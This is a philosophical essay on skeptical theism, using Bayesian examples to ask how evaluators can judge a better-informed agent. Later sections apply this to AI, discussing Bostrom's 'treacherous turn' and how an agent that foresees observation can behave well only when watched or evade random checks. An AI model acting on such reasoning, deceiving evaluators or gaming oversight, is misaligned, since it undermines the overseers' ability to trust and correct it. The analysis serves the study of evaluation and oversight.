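Wykstra originally held that suffering should not reduce our confidence in God at all. Almeida and Oppy show that this is too strong. If there is no reason for permitting an evil, we are certain not to find one. Our failure to find one is therefore evidence that there is none, unless we were certain to fail even if a reason existed, and nobody could have been that sure in advance that every attempt to explain evil would fail. They also imagine that we discover trillions of intelligent beings on other planets, all living in unrelieved misery. On Wykstra's original view, even this would be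 no evidence against God. He withdrew the claim in 1996 and, as Climenhaga reports in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, called it "reckless". The strength of the evidence is still in dispute.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.9 that a much better informed agent means well. She thinks an ill-meaning agent would do something that looks harmful on half of all occasions, and a well-meaning one on 5 per cent of them. She then sees the agent do something that looks harmful. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that it means well should fall to

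(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47.

The result depends on how much more likely an ill-meaning agent is to perform the act than a well-meaning one, here ten times. *Where skeptical theism fails, skeptical atheism prevails* similarly defines strong evidence against God as a fact many times more probable if God does not exist than if he does.

A defender of the agent can reply that 5 per cent is too low. An agent who knows about hidden benefits will more often do things that look harmful to people who don't know about them, as Jill did when she gave B. If the evaluator has to raise the figure to 50 per cent, the act is equally likely from either kind of agent, and her credence stays at 0.9.

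| How often a well-meaning agent does things that look harmful | Credence after one such act | Credence after two |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No idea (anywhere from 0 to 100%) | Between 0 and 0.95 | Between 0 and 0.97 |

The agent's superior knowledge is a reason to raise the figure somewhat, but it doesn't show that the figure should be as high as 50 per cent, which would require hidden benefits to be very common. Greater power is a reason to lower the figure, because it makes harms harder to justify. A high figure is therefore more plausible for a doctor than for God.

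The last column assumes that the two acts are independent once we know the agent's motives. This may be false, because one hidden reason could explain a series of acts. Simek cites a suggestion by Seachris and Zagzebski that whatever justifies God in permitting one evil might also justify him in permitting similar ones. A second harmful-looking act of the same kind would then lower the evaluator's credence by less than the table shows.

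Bergmann would not accept 50 per cent either. On the closely related question of how probable the world's pleasure and pain would be if God existed, he says that we are "in the dark". His position corresponds to the last row of the table, and Climenhaga argues that it is much worse for believers than they suppose. Climenhaga supposes that God's existence starts with a probability of 0.9 and that the evils we observe have a probability of 0.1 if there is no God. If those evils had a probability of 0.001 given God, the probability of God's existence would fall to about 0.08. But if we have no idea how probable the evils are given God, we can say only that the probability of God's existence is somewhere between 0 and 0.989.

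Further evidence does not remove the problem, because favourable evidence only multiplies the odds that God exists, and if those odds may be zero, they may still be zero after multiplication. Climenhaga concludes that anyone who takes Bergmann's position should be an agnostic. Simek argues that our ignorance cannot be limited to single evils, such as the death of the fawn, while leaving us able to judge the total amount of evil. If we cannot estimate the probability of any individual evil, he reasons, we cannot estimate the probability of the whole collection either.

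The lower limit of exactly zero matters a great deal here. Simek discusses a referee's suggestion that the unknown probability might lie in a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1, so that our uncertainty about God need not match our uncertainty about evil. Suppose our evaluator is sure that a well-meaning agent would do harmful-looking things at least 1 per cent of the time. After one such act, her credence that the agent is well-meaning is at least 0.15. If she then learns something a hundred times likelier from a well-meaning agent, it rises to at least 0.95. But she has to know something about how well-meaning agents behave to set even a 1 per cent minimum, and she needs a reason to think the new evidence favours them.

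### Whether we can still judge our own acts

Almeida and Oppy's main objection is that we rely on the same inference whenever we decide what to do. Suppose you could easily stop a murder. You have a strong reason to stop it and have found no reason not to, so you conclude that there is none and that you should intervene. If we cannot say that hidden goods are unlikely to justify God in permitting the murder, it seems we also cannot say that they are unlikely to justify you in permitting it, and you would have no good basis for intervening.

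A consequentialist could answer, as Kagan does about unforeseen effects, that the hidden goods that might come from the murder cancel out those that might come from stopping it, so we should decide by the reasons we can see. This is a good defence of ordinary decisions, but sceptical theists may not be able to use it, because possible goods can cancel out only if we can assign them probabilities. Climenhaga says Bergmann and Michael Rea grant that, on their view, people cannot sensibly assign any probability to their acts having good or bad consequences overall.

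Bergmann and Rea nevertheless deny that sceptical theism by itself undermines ordinary moral practice. According to Almeida and Oppy's *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Bergmann and Rea think the objection would fail even against someone who lacked the background beliefs that most theists have. Those beliefs can help. Almeida and Oppy allowed in their earlier paper that God might have guaranteed that no unknown goods bear on our own moral decisions. A theist who believes this can expect hidden reasons in God's case but not in her own. However, the guarantee comes from theology, whereas sceptical theists usually claim that human limitations alone are enough to block Rowe's inference.

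In *If Everything Happens for a Reason*, Street (2014) argues that belief in God has the same effect even without sceptical theism. She compares God to a neighbour you believe is good. One day you see him stand and watch his child drown in the family pool. You could conclude that he is not good after all, but if you are unshakably convinced that he is, you must conclude that there was a good reason to let the child drown. Believers draw the second conclusion about every evil that has ever happened, so they must think that common sense is very bad at detecting reasons.

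Street's test case is a drunk driver who turns the wrong way onto a motorway with two frightened children in the back of the car. Obviously you should call the police. According to the figures Street used, a fatal drink-driving accident happened every 53 minutes on average in the United States. If God exists, he had a good reason to permit each of them. If his reasons are also reasons for anyone else, there is often good reason to permit such an accident, and you have to ask whether this is one of those occasions.

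Street anticipates the reply that hidden reasons are irrelevant to what you should do on your evidence, since you don't know what they are. She answers that the history of accidents is evidence that such reasons are common.

But this evidence probably does not favour staying silent. If you call the police and they stop the car, God permitted that too, and on the same assumption he had a good reason to. Since he would have a reason to permit either choice, we cannot tell from what he has permitted which one is better. The visible reasons for calling therefore seem as strong as before. Street could respond that common sense has been so wrong about reasons that we should not trust it about the visible ones either.

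God's reasons might instead apply only to God. A parent may let a child trip over a toy so that he learns to tidy up, while a babysitter has no such reason to let him fall. We could then infer nothing about our own duties from what God permits. Street thinks we would have to learn them from what God tells us, but God does not speak clearly to everyone. If he exists, he must have a good reason for being unclear, so we cannot be confident that we have understood him. Believers also cannot insist that God would surely have given us a reliable conscience. That prediction rests on common sense, which would also have led us to predict that he would prevent the accidents.

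This part of the argument assumes that believers cannot learn about right and wrong the way unbelievers do. Street relies here on separate arguments against the view that moral truths are independent of our attitudes. Someone who rejects those arguments can say she knows she should call the police and does not need God to tell her. People who judge a better-informed doctor are in this position, since they did not learn their morality from the doctor.

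Another possible difference is that God permits some evils so that humans have the opportunity, and therefore the duty, to prevent them. That would give God, but not us, a reason not to intervene. Maitzen rejects this defence in discussing the case of Dominick Calhoun, a four-year-old American boy whose mother's boyfriend tortured him to death.

### The cost to praise and trust

The assumption that protects an agent from condemnation also prevents its good conduct from counting in its favour. In the example with a prior credence of 0.9, an ill-meaning agent's acts look harmful half the time. If a well-meaning agent's acts look harmless 95 per cent of the time, ten harmless-looking acts in a row raise the evaluator's credence that the agent means well to more than 0.999. But if she has to allow that a well-meaning agent's acts also look harmful half the time, ten harmless-looking acts are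 equally likely from either agent, and her credence stays at 0.9.

She is still fairly confident that the agent means well, but only because she was confident at the start. Nothing the agent does can give her more reason for trust, and someone who started with a credence of 0.1 could not learn that she was wrong either.

Evaluators may not be able to rely on the agent's word that it means well. Maitzen observes that even God's assertions need not be true, unless we can rule out that God ever has a morally sufficient reason to deceive us. Similarly, an evaluator who thinks the agent may have hidden reasons for harming people can hardly rule out hidden reasons for lying to them. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, Wielenberg attributes the doubt about God's word to the great amount of evil we cannot explain and to what he regards as God's record of deceiving people about future events,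 rather than to sceptical theism. If he is right, evaluators have more reason to trust an agent that has never deceived them, though they have to be able to check its record.

### Arguments about artificial intelligence

Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares sceptical theism with an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about artificial systems far better than humans at achieving their goals. Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed test may not show that such a system is safe to release, because a system with hostile aims might behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He calls this a "treacherous turn". Danaher reads Bostrom as saying that we cannot infer real benevolence from apparent benevolence, much as sceptical theists say that we cannot infer real evil from apparent evil. He notes that the comparison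 is imperfect, partly because believers hold that God made everything, so the whole world is evidence of his intentions, while testers see only a small part of what a system might do.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and does not choose between them. One is that Bostrom's position is absurd, because it would make us suspect even the systems of 2015 of hiding their abilities, and because it resembles David Hume's doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that Bostrom is right and not worried enough, in which case we should stop all research on artificial intelligence. The comparison with Hume seems weak, because a hostile system that knew about the test would have a reason to pass it, while the sun has no motives. The good record of earlier systems is also little reassurance if they could not anticipate their tests. But deception could be possible and still improbable, so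 its possibility does not establish the second conclusion either.

Barta's draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (2023) starts from the old question of whether one being could be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Barta argues that a physical system may be unable to have the greatest possible capability, knowledge and moral alignment at once, because improving one quality of such a system usually means sacrificing some of another. For example, a system might learn something that destroyed its commitment to ethics. If Barta is right, an agent's great knowledge could be a reason to trust it less. However, the argument depends on some gain in capability or intelligence actually reducing alignment, and Barta's scenarios show only that this is conceivable. Even if no system could be perfect in all three respects, one might still be good enough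 to trust.

### What evaluators can still use

Evaluators can learn something about the agent without knowing everything it knows. They can check its predictions and explanations, watch what it does in cases where they know the outcomes themselves, and see whether it breaks rules that apply whatever the outcome. Each method works less well if the agent can foresee the evaluation.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between two drugs for each of ten patients, and in each case one drug is a cure and the other is fatal. Before each patient takes the drug she chose, she tells a medical student that the patient will recover. If she were guessing, the chance of her being right all ten times would be less than one in a thousand. If she were using a test that is 99 per cent accurate, it would be about 90 per cent. Ten recoveries are therefore strong evidence that she knows which drug is the cure, even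 if the student has no idea how she knows.

Accurate predictions are weaker evidence that she means well than that she knows what will happen. A poisoner with the same test could predict just as accurately who would die. She could also make accurate predictions for ten patients to gain the student's trust and then lie about the eleventh. If she lies about one patient in ten, and the student checks twenty cases at random, he has an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. But if she knows which twenty he will check, she can tell the truth about all of them. Random checks are useful only when the agent cannot foresee which cases will be chosen, so they may work on an agent who knows a great deal but not on one with full foreknowledge.

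An explanation can show that a particular act was right, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the combination of Carlson's safe. The student could not have discovered that B was the likely cure, but he can check this by reading Jill's report and calling the laboratory.

An explanation that passes such a check is still good even if the agent foresaw the check. If the laboratory confirms that the test result was B and that the test was 99 per cent accurate, B was the right drug on Jill's evidence, whatever her reason for showing him the report. But the agent can choose which explanations to give and may leave out facts that count against the act. Jill might not mention that the same report listed a dangerous reaction in patients with John's blood type. The student therefore has to ask for the whole report and know enough to notice what is missing. The method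 also can't check reasons of the kind Wykstra had in mind, because the evaluator couldn't understand them even if the agent stated them.

In simpler cases, the evaluator already knows enough to judge. Maitzen imagines three men who each fail to save a toddler from drowning in a lake. One cannot swim, another is too oblivious to notice, and the third likes to watch toddlers drown. They may look alike from the shore. But if an observer knows that a man can swim and has noticed the child, she can rule out the first two explanations. The sceptical theist will reply that an agent who knows a great deal is also more likely to have a good reason that the observer cannot see.

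If an agent expects to be observed, it can save every toddler it sees while observers are present and behave differently when they leave. The conduct they know about might then not be representative of its conduct elsewhere. Bergmann raises a similar doubt about whether the goods we know of are representative of all goods. Foresight also weakens the evidence that harmful-looking acts provide against the agent. An ill-meaning agent that knew it was being observed might do such things only 5 per cent of the time, as a well-meaning agent does. Seeing one would then leave the evaluator's credence that the agent means well at 0.9 instead of lowering it to 0.47. Observation still has a practical benefit, because the agent has to save the toddlers that the observers know about.

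Rules like Sterba's forbid some acts whatever good might come of them, so an evaluator can often recognise a breach without knowing the outcome. She can see that a doctor has forged a patient's consent without knowing any pharmacology. The forgery may still have been right by objective consequentialist standards, because it may have saved the patient's life. Even so, evaluators who care only about outcomes can have good reason to insist on the rule.

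Suppose, with the same drug values, that the evaluators may either let a doctor choose any of the three drugs or require her to give A unless she can prove to them that another is better. They think there is a 0.9 probability that she means well and will cure John, and a 0.1 probability that she will kill him. Letting her choose then has an average value of −10, the same as following a test that is 90 per cent accurate, while the rule guarantees 80. Letting her choose would be better only if their confidence in her passed the threshold that Jill's test had to pass. If she does mean well but cannot prove what she knows, the rule prevents her from curing John, but the evaluators would still be right, on their evidence, to keep it.

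A well-informed agent may be able to get what it wants without breaking a rule that requires consent. If a doctor knows how John would respond to anything she might say, she can pick the words that will make him agree to take drug C. The evaluators see no breach because he consented. They could forbid her to lie, but she may be able to persuade him with true statements alone. A rule against giving C to anyone would stop her however well she could predict him, but it would also stop her from giving C to a patient whom only C could save.
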